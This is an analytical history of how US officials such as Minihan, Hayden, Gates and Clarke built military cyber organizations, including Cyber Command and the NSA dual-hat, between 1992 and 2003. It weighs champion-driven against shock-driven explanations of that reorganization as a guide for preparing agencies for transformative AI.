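# The officials who built US military cyber power, and what their record suggests for AI

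## The institutions, the people and the two explanations

The United States conducts military operations in computer networks through Cyber Command, which is based at Fort Meade, Maryland, alongside the National Security Agency (NSA). The command began work in May 2010, after more than a decade of smaller task forces and a long argument over who should attack foreign networks, who should spy on them and who should protect American ones. Between the early 1990s and 2014, a few officials pushed to settle that argument. They included Richard Clarke at the White House, Robert Gates at the Defense Department and a succession of NSA directors. Most of the bureaucracy had other priorities. Accounts of the period differ on how much of the outcome to credit to these officials and how much to a run of alarming break-ins.

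The answer can help people who want US security agencies to prepare for transformative AI, meaning AI able to change economies and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution. They can use it to decide whether to spend their effort on finding and equipping sympathetic officials or on drawing up plans for a crisis that compels attention. Network warfare is a fairly recent case of the US military reorganizing itself around a new technology, and several participants have described it publicly.

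### Agencies and laws

Military planners came to divide the work into computer network attack (disrupting an adversary's systems), exploitation (spying on them) and defense (protecting one's own). In the 1990s no single organization did all three.

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and secures the government's own sensitive systems. It is part of the Defense Department, and a serving general or admiral directs it. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs the department's shared communications networks. DISA and the communications units of the armed services did most of the daily work of keeping those networks running and keeping intruders out. Strategic Command controls US nuclear forces. It was also responsible for military cyber operations from 2002 to 2018, chiefly because it absorbed the duties of Space Command, which had been responsible for them before. Congress created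 the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004, after the September 11 attacks, to coordinate the intelligence agencies, shape their budgets and advise the president. The director has influence over the NSA but does not command the agency, which stayed inside the Defense Department.

The law reinforced the division. In the US Code, the compilation of federal statutes, Title 10 governs the armed forces and Title 50 contains most of the law on intelligence. Orders for an attack under Title 10 go from the president through the secretary of defense to a military commander, and the armed services committees of Congress oversee the attack. Different managers direct spying under Title 50, and the intelligence committees oversee it. A covert action needs a written presidential finding, although Congress exempted "traditional military activities" from that requirement.

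These rules classify operations by purpose and chain of command, even when the technique is the same. An operator who has broken into a foreign server to read its files can often use the same access to shut it down. But the two missions have conflicting interests, because an attack usually reveals the break-in and ends the spying. In the 1990s, the NSA had the access and the skilled people but no authority to attack, while military commanders had the authority but little of the access. Neither title bars one officer from holding a post under each, and the department eventually gave one officer both posts.

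*Our History*, U.S. Cyber Command's official account, traces the command back to a 1998 joint task force for network defense that worked alongside DISA. The Defense Department soon added the military's few attack planners to the task force and put it under Space Command, then under Strategic Command in 2002. In 2004 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld split it into the Joint Task Force for Global Network Operations (JTF-GNO), which handled defense under the director of DISA, and the Joint Functional Component Command for Network Warfare (JFCC-NW), which handled attack under the director of the NSA. Warner explains in *US Cyber Command's First Decade*, a Hoover Institution essay, that Rumsfeld wanted to keep both under one senior commander while letting each grow into its task.

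So from 2005 the NSA director both ran a spy agency and planned military attacks, an arrangement officials call the dual-hat. In 2010 the two bodies merged into Cyber Command, again with the NSA director in charge. The new command was at first "sub-unified", meaning it sat beneath a larger command, Strategic Command. In May 2018 it became a full combatant command, on a level with Strategic Command.

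### The officials

| Official | Posts and dates | What the post controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Mike McConnell, Navy vice admiral | NSA director, 1992–1996; Director of National Intelligence, 2007–2009 | At the NSA, interception and its workforce; as national director, coordination, budgets and regular access to the president |
| Kenneth Minihan, Air Force lieutenant general | NSA director, 1996–1999 | Interception and its workforce |
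| Michael Hayden, Air Force general | NSA director, 1999–2005; CIA director, 2006–2009 | Interception, then human intelligence and covert action |
| Richard Clarke, civilian | National coordinator for security, infrastructure protection and counterterrorism, 1998–2001; presidential adviser on cyberspace security, 2001–2003 | The White House agenda and interagency meetings; no troops and no large budget |
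| Keith Alexander, Army general | NSA director, 2005–2014; head of JFCC-NW, 2005–2010; commander of Cyber Command, 2010–2014 | Interception and military network attack; from 2010, network defense as well |
| Robert Gates, civilian | Secretary of Defense, 2006–2011 | The whole department, including the power to reorganize commands below the top level |

Of these six, only Gates could order the military to reorganize. The others had to persuade a secretary of defense, a president or Congress. Gates is therefore hard to place in any explanation based on individuals, because he both advocated change and was the man other advocates had to persuade.

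### Entrepreneurs, windows and focusing events

The vocabulary for this kind of question comes largely from the political scientist John Kingdon, who set out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) to explain why Washington takes up some problems and neglects others that are just as serious. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes his answer as three streams that flow more or less separately. The problem stream holds the troubles competing for officials' attention. The policy stream holds proposals, many of them devised long before anyone asked for them. The politics stream holds party control, interest groups and the national mood. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join a problem to a proposal while the politics are favorable. For military networks, the problem might be a serious intrusion, the proposal a plan to merge attack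 and defense, and the favorable politics a defense secretary willing to overrule the services.

Kingdon called the person who does this joining a policy entrepreneur. *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* (Mintrom 2019) quotes his definition, in which entrepreneurs may work inside or outside government and are distinguished by their willingness to invest "time, energy, reputation, and sometimes money" in the hope of a later return. Here, "champion" means an official who spends those resources, and often his position too, on getting a particular proposal adopted. The definition excludes an official who merely held office when a change went through. Mintrom also cautions that entrepreneurs nearly always work in teams, and that books about them tend to give the credit to one person. This caution applies especially to generals and cabinet secretaries.

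Kingdon also coined "focusing event" for the crisis or disaster that pushes a problem forward. Thomas Birkland defined the term more precisely in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. In the definition that DeLeo and colleagues reproduce, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, causes or suggests possible harm to an identifiable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time.

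Network intrusions fit this badly. In 1998 military administrators noticed a series of intrusions into government systems, which investigators named Moonlight Maze. By Warner's account, an FBI official was describing such break-ins to Congress in 1999; cleared officials had known about them well before that. The public saw nothing comparable to televised pictures of an oil spill. An intrusion can still alarm the few people who matter, so "shock" here means any sudden event that makes a problem hard for leaders to ignore, whether or not the public hears of it. But when pressure comes through classified briefings instead of from voters, the officials who give the briefings have a good deal of control over who feels the shock and how strongly. A director of the NSA is very well placed to exercise that control.

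Exercises raise a similar difficulty. In 1997 an NSA team attacked US military networks in a test called Eligible Receiver, and the results worried senior leaders. Birkland (2019), in the conference draft *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, reserves the term "focusing event" for events that the main actors could not have planned to their own advantage. By that standard an exercise is a tool that champions use rather than a focusing event, even if it frightens its audience.

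Birkland concedes a larger weakness in his theory, which is that nobody can tell how much an event mattered until its effects appear, and he looks for them over about two years. This risks circular reasoning. A historian who knows that Cyber Command exists can always find an intrusion that "caused" it and ignore the intrusions after which nothing happened. Birkland now holds that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but do not make policy on their own. DeLeo and colleagues show how much the outcomes vary. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long stalemate in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, whereas school shootings repeatedly seize attention but seldom change the law.

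### Two accounts of how militaries change

Kingdon built his theory from interviews about health care and transportation. Armed forces are more closed and hierarchical, and they have their own literature. Its founding text is Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. According to Griffin's *Military Innovation Studies* (2017), Posen argues that change depends on the relationship between powerful outsiders and creative insiders, whom he calls mavericks. Military organizations prefer routine, so civilian leaders have to intervene. Civilians lack the expertise to write doctrine themselves, so they need an officer who already agrees with them. Posen also drew on balance-of-power theory to argue that civilians pay closer attention to their armed forces as foreign threats grow. His model therefore includes both champions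 and shocks, because foreign threats prompt civilians to act and they then push the service to change.

Stephen Rosen disagreed about where the impulse to innovate comes from. According to one reviewer's summary, his *Winning the Next War* (1991) finds that civilian leaders and thinkers have little influence on innovation. It depends instead on a contest inside the service, which senior officers win by offering a new idea of how to fight and by protecting the careers of younger officers who take it up. Officers who practice the new way of war must be able to become admirals or generals, or ambitious people will avoid it.

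Rosen's best-known example is Rear Admiral William Moffett, first chief of the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics. Moffett had made his career in battleships, and aviators at first objected to his appointment. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014) recounts how he won them over by arguing for the aircraft carrier in terms the Navy could accept and by fighting for power within the officer corps. Rosen put the process at 24 years, from 1919, when the Navy's General Board first considered naval aviation, to 1943, when carrier doctrine was settled. Moffett died in an airship crash in 1933, before the process was complete. Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) reopens Rosen's claim that major innovation happens mainly in peacetime.

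Posen would focus on Gates, Rumsfeld and Clarke, and on the officers they chose, while Rosen would ask what became of the captains and majors. Later scholars added other causes. Griffin credits Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff with identifying three routes to change: senior leaders who reshape a service's culture, an external shock, and imitation of other militaries. *Subcultural Influence on Military Innovation* (White, 2019) argues that US cyber doctrine emerged mainly from bargaining among groups within each service, rather than from champions or shocks. These groups interpreted the new technology through their past operational experience.

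### The rival claims and five tests

The champion-driven account holds that reorganization happened because particular officials prepared it and pushed it through. SLDinfo's *The "Lead User" Approach to Transformation*, a commentary on defense reform, makes the broadest version of this claim, that every real change needs a protector with standing and a tolerance for political risk, because a bureaucracy will otherwise keep the new capability in working groups until the money runs out. Warner's judgment that Cyber Command took shape "more by design than by fortuitous chance" also lends this account some support, though the design may have been the institution's rather than any particular official's.

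In the shock-driven account, the military reorganized because an event forced leaders to act. Many popular histories of cyber conflict follow this pattern, describing a series of wake-up calls. In the strict version, military cultures change only after shocks as severe as the defeats of Germany and Japan in the Second World War. *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the US military changed without a "cyber Pearl Harbor".

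Almost nobody holds either claim in its pure form, and Kingdon's own theory needs both an opening and a person to use it. The useful disagreement is over which of the two was scarce. If serious intrusions happened every year or two but capable champions were rarer, the champions explain the timing and shape of what followed. If several champions had sound proposals that went nowhere until one particular event, the event explains more. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars apply Kingdon's scheme superficially, without tying its concepts to their results. Asking the same five questions about every case gives some protection against that.

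1. Was the proposal on the table before the shock? A dated memo, budget request or speech settles this best. Bureaucracies contain proposals for nearly everything, so the earlier version has to match the later outcome on the main point, usually who would command what, and someone with standing has to have pressed for it. A match means that the shock at most opened a window.

2. Did the decision-maker change his mind after it? The shock-driven account needs a leader who was opposed or indifferent beforehand and who acted soon afterward, within roughly Birkland's two years. The evidence is delicate. An official who wants to justify an unpopular reorganization has good reason to cite an emergency, and a memoir written years later may shorten the interval.

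3. What did champions achieve without a shock? Quiet years are informative here. Rosen's theory implies steady progress in them on doctrine and careers. If champions obtained only studies and committees, that counts against the champion-driven account.

4. What did shocks produce without a champion? Every intrusion that led to nothing belongs in the tally. So do those that merely brought more money, since DeLeo and colleagues observe that much legislation after a disaster funds existing programs without examining whether they work. The comparison is strongest where several organizations faced the same event and only one had a champion.

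5. What lasted after the champion left? An office that exists because one person has the president's ear tends to shrink when that person goes. Commands, budget lines and career paths are sturdier. Survival is weaker evidence than it looks, however. An institution may outlast its founder because the founder built well, or because the threat kept growing and any successor would have needed something similar.

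## NSA directors claim computer attack as a mission, 1992–2005

When Mike McConnell became director of the NSA in 1992, the agency could copy files from a foreign computer but had no authority to damage it. In January 2005 Michael Hayden, the second director after McConnell, took command of the military body that planned such damage. The NSA gained this mission through directives, staff negotiations and a well-timed exercise.

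### Information warfare under McConnell

In December 1992 the Defense Department issued a top secret directive on information warfare. Slayton's *What Is a Cyber Warrior?*, a history of the military's computer specialists, quotes the directive's definition of information warfare as a "competition of opposing information systems", pursued through signals intelligence and through disrupting an enemy's command of its forces. Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, was the NSA's main business, so the agency had a role in information warfare from the start. Information warfare still had little to do with computers, and its accepted methods were secrecy about one's own plans, deception, psychological operations, electronic warfare and physical destruction. The declassified part of the directive does not mention attacks on computer networks, though about 14 lines remain secret.

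During McConnell's four years, the services set up information warfare offices, mostly inside their signals intelligence branches. The Air Force opened a center in San Antonio in 1993, the Navy put a group in its code-breaking organization in 1994, and the Army added one to its intelligence command in 1995. These branches already worked closely with the NSA and had begun to watch networks for intruders.

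Navy Captain William Gravell, who ran the Joint Staff's information warfare division, was trying to interest companies in protecting the civilian networks the military relied on. Their lawyers and stockholders did not want to hear that the companies were engaged in "warfare", so Roger Callahan of the NSA suggested "information assurance" instead. By 1995 the division had taken that name.

It is hard to establish how much of this McConnell caused. Slayton gives the leading roles in the mid-1990s to Kenneth Minihan, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski of the Joint Staff and a few Air Force officers. William Black, the NSA director's special assistant for information warfare, looked back on the period in a 1997 essay in *CRYPTOLOG*, the agency's classified in-house journal, without naming any director. The NSA's involvement certainly grew under McConnell, but he may have presided over that growth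 rather than pushed for it. The case for him as a champion rests more on his later work as Director of National Intelligence.

### Minihan and the delegation of March 1997

Minihan, who succeeded McConnell in February 1996, had been campaigning for some time. In 1994 he commanded the Air Intelligence Agency in San Antonio while the Air Force was preparing to support an American invasion of Haiti. A junior officer who had once manipulated telephone systems to get free calls worked out how to tie up every phone line in Haiti. The country's air defenses communicated over those lines, so American aircraft could have flown in undetected. Negotiators led by Jimmy Carter persuaded Haiti's military rulers to step down before anyone tried it, but the plan impressed Minihan.

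That fall Minihan moved to the Air Force's senior intelligence staff post, where he argued for a squadron that would attack and defend networks under Title 10, as a fighting unit rather than an intelligence unit. Colonel Walter Rhoads, a fighter pilot who had directed the Haiti planning, made the same case to his own superiors. In August 1995 the Air Force ordered the formation of the 609th Information Warfare Squadron. In his next job, as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Minihan struggled to persuade others to take computer security seriously. In June 1998 Air Force leaders decided to close the squadron to save money and personnel, and most of its work went back to an intelligence organization.

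At the NSA he had an agency with the right skills, and it soon gained the authority to develop computer network attack techniques, which Black says the secretary of defense delegated on March 3, 1997. Orders to use those techniques would still have to come through a military commander. The Washington Times (2013), reporting the release of the journal, identified the secretary as William Cohen and presented the journal as evidence that the NSA had engaged in cyberwarfare for more than a decade, but Black's text supports only the narrower claim that the agency was authorized to develop techniques.

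Black justified the arrangement by comparing it to the government's decision after the Second World War to put code making and code breaking in a single agency. The government did so because the two rested on the same skills, he wrote, and both improved. He proposed the word "cyberology" for the skill that attack, exploitation and protection had in common, and he expected all three to benefit from being worked on together. He also predicted that an adversary's armed forces would depend almost wholly on computer-controlled infrastructure that civilians ran and nobody protected, so an attacker with access to it would have what he called a "digital coercion" option. Another contributor, whose name the censors removed, was already answering the complaint that the NSA was taking other agencies' missions. He wrote that the missions of different agencies were beginning to overlap and that nobody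 was trying to steal them.

Cohen had been in office for less than two months when he made the delegation, so the staff work had presumably begun under his predecessor. A Defense Department directive of December 1996 had already defined computer network attack. The delegation came three months before Eligible Receiver and almost a year before the intrusions of 1998, so neither can have caused it.

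### Eligible Receiver 97

Warnings about the defense of military networks had produced little change. Between April 1990 and May 1991, teenagers in the Netherlands broke into at least 34 Defense Department computers. While the United States was preparing for war with Iraq, they offered to sell Saddam Hussein the use of what they had found for $1 million. Iraq did not take up the offer, which could have disrupted supplies to American troops. In 1994 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, concluded that the department was spending far too little on protecting its networks. Neither the break-ins nor the task force's warning led to a joint organization with authority over military networks.

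Minihan staged a demonstration through Eligible Receiver, an exercise the Joint Staff ran every year, without notice to the participants, to test how well commands and agencies worked together. At his proposal, the 1997 exercise included a network intrusion for the first time. The NSA supplied the attackers, a "red team" (people who play the enemy) of about 25. The results shocked the officers who received them, but Minihan had arranged the demonstration to make his case.

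Martelle (2018) reconstructed the scenario in *Eligible Receiver 97*, written for the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, using declassified documents and the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*. The red team played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba who wanted to force a change in American policy toward those countries. In the first phase, they attacked the power grids and emergency telephone lines of eight American cities. In the second, they attacked the military's telephones, fax machines and computers, starting with US Pacific Command and moving on to the Pentagon. The third phase was physical, and did not appear in public accounts until 2018. Participants playing North Korean commandos hijacked a ship at sea, and in the script, attackers seized four civilian hostages in raids on satellite tracking stations in Guam and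 Hawaii. A team drawn from several agencies had to recommend responses as events unfolded.

The infrastructure and commando attacks were largely scripted, but the intrusions into military networks were real. Using equipment and software that anyone could obtain, the red team broke into the systems of Pacific Command, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and several other joint headquarters. The Joint Staff had set aside two weeks for the exercise, with two more in reserve, but stopped it after four days. Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, said afterward that they had done only about 30 percent of what they could have. Much of the access came easily because people gave out passwords over the telephone or left them in the trash, and administrators had not fixed well-known flaws.

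Some later accounts overstate the team's success. Kaplan wrote that it penetrated the whole defense establishment's network, but Abernethy himself described how a marine at Pacific Command noticed an intrusion, reconfigured his firewall and kept the team out of a major target. The intrusion detection systems had also worked well, but their reports arrived two weeks late.

Slides in the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* list planned briefings on the results for the conference of combatant commanders on June 25, a presidential commission on critical infrastructure on June 26, the services on July 2 and the secretary of defense on July 3. Mobile briefing teams from the NSA and DISA were to spread the results further. Minihan's agency helped propose the test, carry out the attack and explain what it meant.

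He did persuade the Joint Staff that something was badly wrong. Brigadier General John Campbell, another fighter pilot, headed the division that had monitored the exercise around the clock. When Campbell's staff briefed General Peter Pace, the Joint Staff's director of operations, they found that their recommendations went to organizations across the department and that no single organization could take charge of them all. Pace ended the meeting early and told them to find out who should lead.

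### A task force outside the NSA

By November 1997 the services' operations deputies were considering several options for defending their networks, including giving the job to DISA or the NSA. Campbell recalled that the services did not want any outside agency telling them how to run their networks, and that putting a support agency in charge was a "non-starter". He and his colleagues settled on a new joint task force with proper military authority. Although the exercise had demonstrated the NSA's skill, the services kept the agency from taking over their defenses.

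On February 3, 1998, Air Force monitors in San Antonio noticed an intruder in computers at Andrews Air Force Base, just outside Washington. Investigators named the case Solar Sunrise, after the Solaris operating system, which had a known flaw that let the intruder in. The culprits were two teenagers in the San Francisco suburbs, helped by an 18-year-old in Israel, and police had arrested all three by the end of the month. According to slides that the Department of Defense later declassified, the case "confirmed" Eligible Receiver's findings of unresolved legal questions, no effective warning system and too little intrusion detection.

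Soon after the discovery, John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, gathered about 30 people in the Pentagon and asked who was in charge. Campbell ended up in charge, though he could not remember later whether he had raised his hand or somebody had poked him. Pace had asked the same question the previous summer, and the idea of a task force was already circulating. Slayton judges that the intrusions made the work more urgent. The sequence of events supports little more than that, and it does not suggest that Hamre had opposed the plan before February and changed his mind.

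The remaining dispute was over where to put the task force. In May 1998 the services' deputies endorsed San Antonio, home of the military's information warfare centers. DISA's director, Lieutenant General David Kelley, then offered the use of his agency's network operations center in Washington, and the task force went there. It began work on December 30, 1998, as the Joint Task Force for Computer Network Defense, with Campbell in command. The plan gave it 19 posts: ten for operations, five for intelligence and four for communications. Route Fifty's *Cybervillains come under fire* (1999) put its first-year budget at $5.2 million, a cost that DISA and the services shared.

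The task force's remit was narrow as well. DISA and the Joint Staff's communications directorate wanted it to also prevent break-ins by testing networks for weaknesses. The services strongly resisted, according to an October 1998 paper by Jay Healey, an Air Force intelligence officer. They would accept a task force that fought intruders but not one that inspected how they maintained their networks. "We don't fix computers," the task force's chief of operations said a year later.

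Martelle holds that Eligible Receiver "led directly" to the organization that became Cyber Command, but eighteen months of bargaining separated the exercise from the task force. The people who have done most to keep the exercise known also took part in these events. Navy Captain Michael Sare, who led the red team, campaigned for years with Abernethy and Campbell to have the records declassified. Slayton observes that the familiar account of successive "wake-up calls" began in the 1990s as an argument by Defense Department insiders who wanted more attention for network operations. The exercise did change the department's agenda, but it is famous partly because of the people who used it to make their case.

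Moonlight Maze, the other major case of 1998, was more serious than Solar Sunrise but had less visible effect on the organization. In June 2001, three years after the intrusions came to light, task force investigators still had not solved it. They suspected Russia but could not be certain, as Captain Robert West of the task force admitted in Government Executive's *Defense anti-hacking office goes on the offensive* (2001). Solar Sunrise was the work of teenagers, but it came when a half-finished proposal needed impetus.

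The task force grew and gained a second mission. Space Command took over network defense in October 1999 and received the attack mission a year later (U.S. Space Command, 2000). It then decided to merge the two under one operational commander. U.S. Space Command's *Implementation Plan for the Establishment of the Joint Task Force Computer Network* cites the experience of the previous 18 months as the reason for the merger. That timing agrees with press reports that the renamed Joint Task Force for Computer Network Operations formally began in April 2001. Histories that date the change to 2000 use the date when the attack mission was transferred.

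Sources disagree on the task force's size. The higher count is 122 positions and a budget of $26 million by October 2002. U.S. Strategic Command's *Joint Task Force-Computer Network Operations* (2002), a fact sheet dated September 30 of that year, gives 47 authorized positions and $5.1 million, but its budget figure is from fiscal year 2001, so its numbers may have been out of date. Two press reports fit the higher count better. Air Force Magazine (2001) had reported that the staff would grow to 145 from about 25 at the start, and Government Executive's *U.S. “cyber army” stands ready for war* (2003) counted about 150 people in February 2003. Even by the higher count, the task force was very small for an organization covering the whole department's networks.

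### Hayden and the second hat

Hayden had commanded the Air Intelligence Agency in San Antonio not long after Minihan. In The Christian Science Monitor's *The making of America's cyberweapons*, an extract from his 2016 memoir, he recalls that his staff there discussed cyberspace as a place where states would fight, alongside land, sea, air and space. When Deputy Secretary of Defense William Lynn published the same idea in 2010, it seemed to Hayden that Lynn had copied their notes. Memoirs tend to exaggerate a writer's foresight, but a 1995 paper supports Hayden's account. In it, Major Andrew Weaver of the Air Force's doctrine staff described information as a new realm of operations comparable to the others. The Air Force chief of staff endorsed the paper.

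Naval officers were more skeptical. Robert Gourley, an intelligence officer, wrote in 1997 that one could no more fight in cyberspace than walk around inside a Picasso. He nevertheless became the first intelligence officer of Campbell's task force. The Joint Chiefs adopted the idea in 2004. Warner notes that the National Military Strategy that year listed cyberspace among the domains in which American forces had to operate.

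When Hayden took over the NSA in 1999, it had more pressing problems than computer attack. In the Miller Center's *Interview with Michael V. Hayden* (2019), recorded in 2012, he describes an agency that had lost funding throughout the 1990s while the world's telephone and data systems changed around it. Staff kept adding equipment to the NSA's own network without much of a plan, until it failed and the agency produced nothing for about three days. Hayden handed the agency's internal computing to a private contractor. He also had little standing at the White House, where he attended only one or two meetings in the Clinton years, about computer exports. He became a regular visitor after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which had nothing to do with American networks but gave the NSA's director access that his predecessors had lacked.

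By early 2005, Hayden writes, the NSA housed three large enterprises that had developed over about a decade. They were the Threat Operations Center, which handled defense; Tailored Access Operations, which broke into foreign computers to spy; and JFCC-NW.

Warner and Slayton date the split of the joint task force to 2004, and Hayden says the government set up JFCC-NW in January 2005, but the two dates refer to different steps. On January 10, 2003, President George W. Bush assigned the military's information operations to Strategic Command. Nextgov's *DOD plans network attack task force* (2003) reported the next month that the command would divide the task force into one body for defense and another for attack, so the plan was public well over a year before anyone carried it out. Nextgov's *DOD forms cyberattack task force* (2003) reported that the Defense Department had neither a formal strategy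 for launching such attacks at that time nor a policy on when to use them.

The Intercept's *New Staff Supports Network Attack* (2018) reproduces an item from an internal NSA newsletter of October 21, 2004, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. According to the item, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved a proposal in the summer of 2004 from the head of Strategic Command to delegate a large part of the information operations mission to the NSA's director. Hayden became the command's deputy commander for network attack planning and integration, with a new support staff at Fort Meade. The item does not mention JFCC-NW. Rumsfeld's decision and the creation of JTF-GNO for defense therefore date to 2004, and the attack staff became a separate component command in January 2005.

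According to the newsletter, over about two years of discussion, NSA representatives persuaded the Joint Staff and the rest of the department that the NSA had the nation's best capability for spying through networks, that attack used similar tools and techniques ("If you can exploit it, you can attack it"), and that the experts at Fort Meade could therefore provide both. This was Black's 1997 argument without the new word. The new staff's chief and his deputy came from the Information Operations Technology Center, which Black had helped to establish.

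On the first of the five tests, the proposal had been available for seven years, in a form close to the eventual outcome. None of these accounts links the decision to a particular intrusion. Wars played some part on the defensive side. Slayton reports that operations in Afghanistan and Iraq had shown the importance of protecting networks, and that this was why the old task force returned to defense alone. On the attack side, patient staff work by an agency with a strong technical claim to the mission seems to explain most of the decision.

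### Attacks that could "harass"

Hayden led JFCC-NW only briefly. A month after it began, Bush announced that he would nominate Hayden as deputy to the new Director of National Intelligence, and the Senate confirmed him in late April. The organization he left still had limited weapons. Hayden compares the military's network attacks in 2004 and 2005 to spraying graffiti on subway cars, writing, "We could harass but we weren't decisive." Before the invasion of Iraq, the attackers had e-mailed Iraqi officials to warn them of what was coming, which did little more than annoy them. During the Balkan wars, they had made the phone of Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian leader, ring incessantly, but Hayden knows of no evidence that this shortened the conflict.

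Hayden gives technical reasons for the weakness. An attacker has to get into the target first, and access that took months or years to gain can vanish when the owner installs a routine upgrade. The tool usually has to be built by hand for that one target, so a commander cannot stockpile it like a bomb. The attack may also break other things. In Hayden's composite of a White House meeting, officers offer to cut the power to a military facility, and the national security adviser asks what else is on the same network. They answer that it covers 30 or 40 square miles, including four or perhaps five hospitals. The adviser asks them to come back another time, and the same thing happens at the next two meetings.

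Hayden compared his colleagues to the enthusiasts for bombing before the Second World War, who also had more theory than results. He thought secrecy made this worse, because few of the people in the room understood the weapons and few others could discuss them. The United States thus had an organization for network attack well before anyone had shown that network attack could do much. Shocks alone don't easily explain this, since there was no American success to build on and, on the attack side, no single defeat to respond to.

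### Whether views follow posts

Hayden became director of the CIA in 2006 and dealt with computer attack from outside the NSA. Before one anniversary of the September 11 attacks, senior officials approved a plan to keep a new video by Osama bin Laden off the internet. Some of the websites that al-Qaeda meant to use could be controlled by agreement, but others had to be knocked offline. One of the sites to be knocked offline was meant to attract jihadists and belonged to a Middle Eastern government that was helping the United States against terrorism.

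The attack worked, and the anniversary passed without the video. But the partner government guessed who was responsible, and every time it rebuilt the site the attackers took it down again. The CIA's regional experts complained to Hayden. He called General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and with Cartwright's approval promised his foreign counterpart that the attacks would stop within 24 hours. The attacks continued, and Hayden says he still cannot explain why. He then told the partner that the CIA did not support the operation and that he could not stop it. Cartwright later apologized to the partner in person. Hayden told Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, to "put us down as opposed" and said the CIA would stay away from future meetings on cyber operations until someone devised better controls.

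Much of this history supports the old Washington saying that where officials stand depends on where they sit. The services objected to outsiders running their networks, DISA's director lobbied to host the task force, and the NSA's staff concluded that attack belonged with the NSA. As commander of JFCC-NW, Hayden would have been responsible for the operation's success, but as head of the CIA he was responsible for the friendship it damaged.

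Hayden did not, however, change his mind about the weapons. By his account, the CIA had no objection to cyber operations in principle and ran a growing cyber force of its own, and his complaint was about control. After he left government, the Stuxnet worm disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. He thought the attack was almost entirely a good thing, though he worried about the precedent. Minihan was consistent too, pressing for network warfare in San Antonio, on the Air Staff, at the Defense Intelligence Agency and at the NSA. But all four were intelligence jobs, so his consistency is weaker evidence than Hayden's. The evidence on Hayden is also limited, because the only account of the quarrel used here is his own.

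The two cases suggest that an official who changes jobs may keep his belief in a new technology, but is much more likely to change his mind about who should control it and what it is worth risking. This limits the credit any one director deserves for the 2004 decision. Minihan's enthusiasm was his own, and he staged an exercise that another director might not have thought of. But NSA staff argued under both Minihan and Hayden that whoever can spy on a network should also attack it, and they would very probably have argued the same under someone else.

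## Richard Clarke in the White House, 1998–2003

While the NSA's directors were claiming a mission their own staff could carry out, Richard Clarke was trying to protect civilian infrastructure that belonged to other people: telephone networks, power grids, banks and the systems of civilian agencies. His program did not include network attack, and the Defense Department protected its own systems.

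Clarke was a career civil servant who had worked at the State Department. According to the *Adaptation* section of the 9/11 Commission's report, Bill Clinton's first national security adviser kept him on from the previous administration, where he had handled crime, narcotics and terrorism, a portfolio known as "drugs and thugs". He soon chaired the interagency committee on counterterrorism. In 1998 Samuel Berger, by then the national security adviser, proposed a larger job for him, and Clinton made him national coordinator for security, infrastructure protection and counterterrorism.

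### What the 1998 directives gave and withheld

Clarke's job came with two presidential directives, both dated May 22, 1998. According to the White House's *Summary of PDD 62 and PDD 63* (1998), PDD 63 built on an October 1997 report by a presidential commission on critical infrastructure. In *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), Clinton set a deadline of 2000 for a first working capability, and required that by May 2003 the country be able to keep any disruption of essential services "brief, infrequent, manageable, geographically isolated and minimally detrimental".

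Every department had 180 days to write a plan for protecting its own systems and two years to carry it out. Clinton assigned each sector of the economy a lead agency, such as the Treasury for banks and the Energy Department for electric power. He expanded an existing FBI organization into the National Infrastructure Protection Center, which was to issue warnings and investigate attacks. Private companies owned most of the systems at risk, and he asked them to take part voluntarily. The government would regulate only after a "material failure of the market".

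The companion directive, the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-62* (1998, declassified in 2014), sets out Clarke's own powers most clearly. He chaired three groups of senior officials, on terrorism, critical infrastructure and preparedness for weapons of mass destruction. He also sat as a full member of the cabinet-level Principals Committee when it discussed his subjects, which the 9/11 Commission calls highly unusual for a White House staffer. He could only offer advice on spending, during the normal budget process. Both directives contain a clause to the effect that he would not direct the agencies.

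The drafters wrote that clause deliberately. By the commission's account, they confined Clarke's authority in "precise and limiting language" because of concerns about the new post, particularly Attorney General Janet Reno's. The commission also says that parts of the bureaucracy distrusted any operating instruction from the White House because of the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, in which White House staff secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted money to Nicaraguan rebels. Clarke publicly accepted the limit. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Richard Clarke* (1998), he told reporters that his office worked on policy, not operations, and often did not know the details of a particular attack.

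### Committees, deadlines and warnings

Clarke had to borrow his planning staff from government departments, which paid for the people they lent. The staff worked in an office that would write a national plan for protecting infrastructure. The office moved to the Commerce Department in the fall of 1998 and was due to close three years later unless the president extended it.

The deadlines had limited effect. In September 1998, agencies still did not understand the directive, according to Route Fifty's *Condon* (1998). Clinton released the national plan in January 2000, about 20 months after ordering it. It was labeled "Version 1.0" and subtitled "An Invitation to a Dialogue". Agencies were due to carry out their own plans by May of that year. Ten months later, the NASA Office of Inspector General (2001) sent Clarke observations from a review of the agencies' progress by 21 inspectors general,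 who had completed the first of four phases. Clinton had also ordered an advisory council of infrastructure companies and local officials, with Clarke as its executive director. It never met during Clinton's presidency, according to a critical essay on Directive 63 published by the Hoover Institution.

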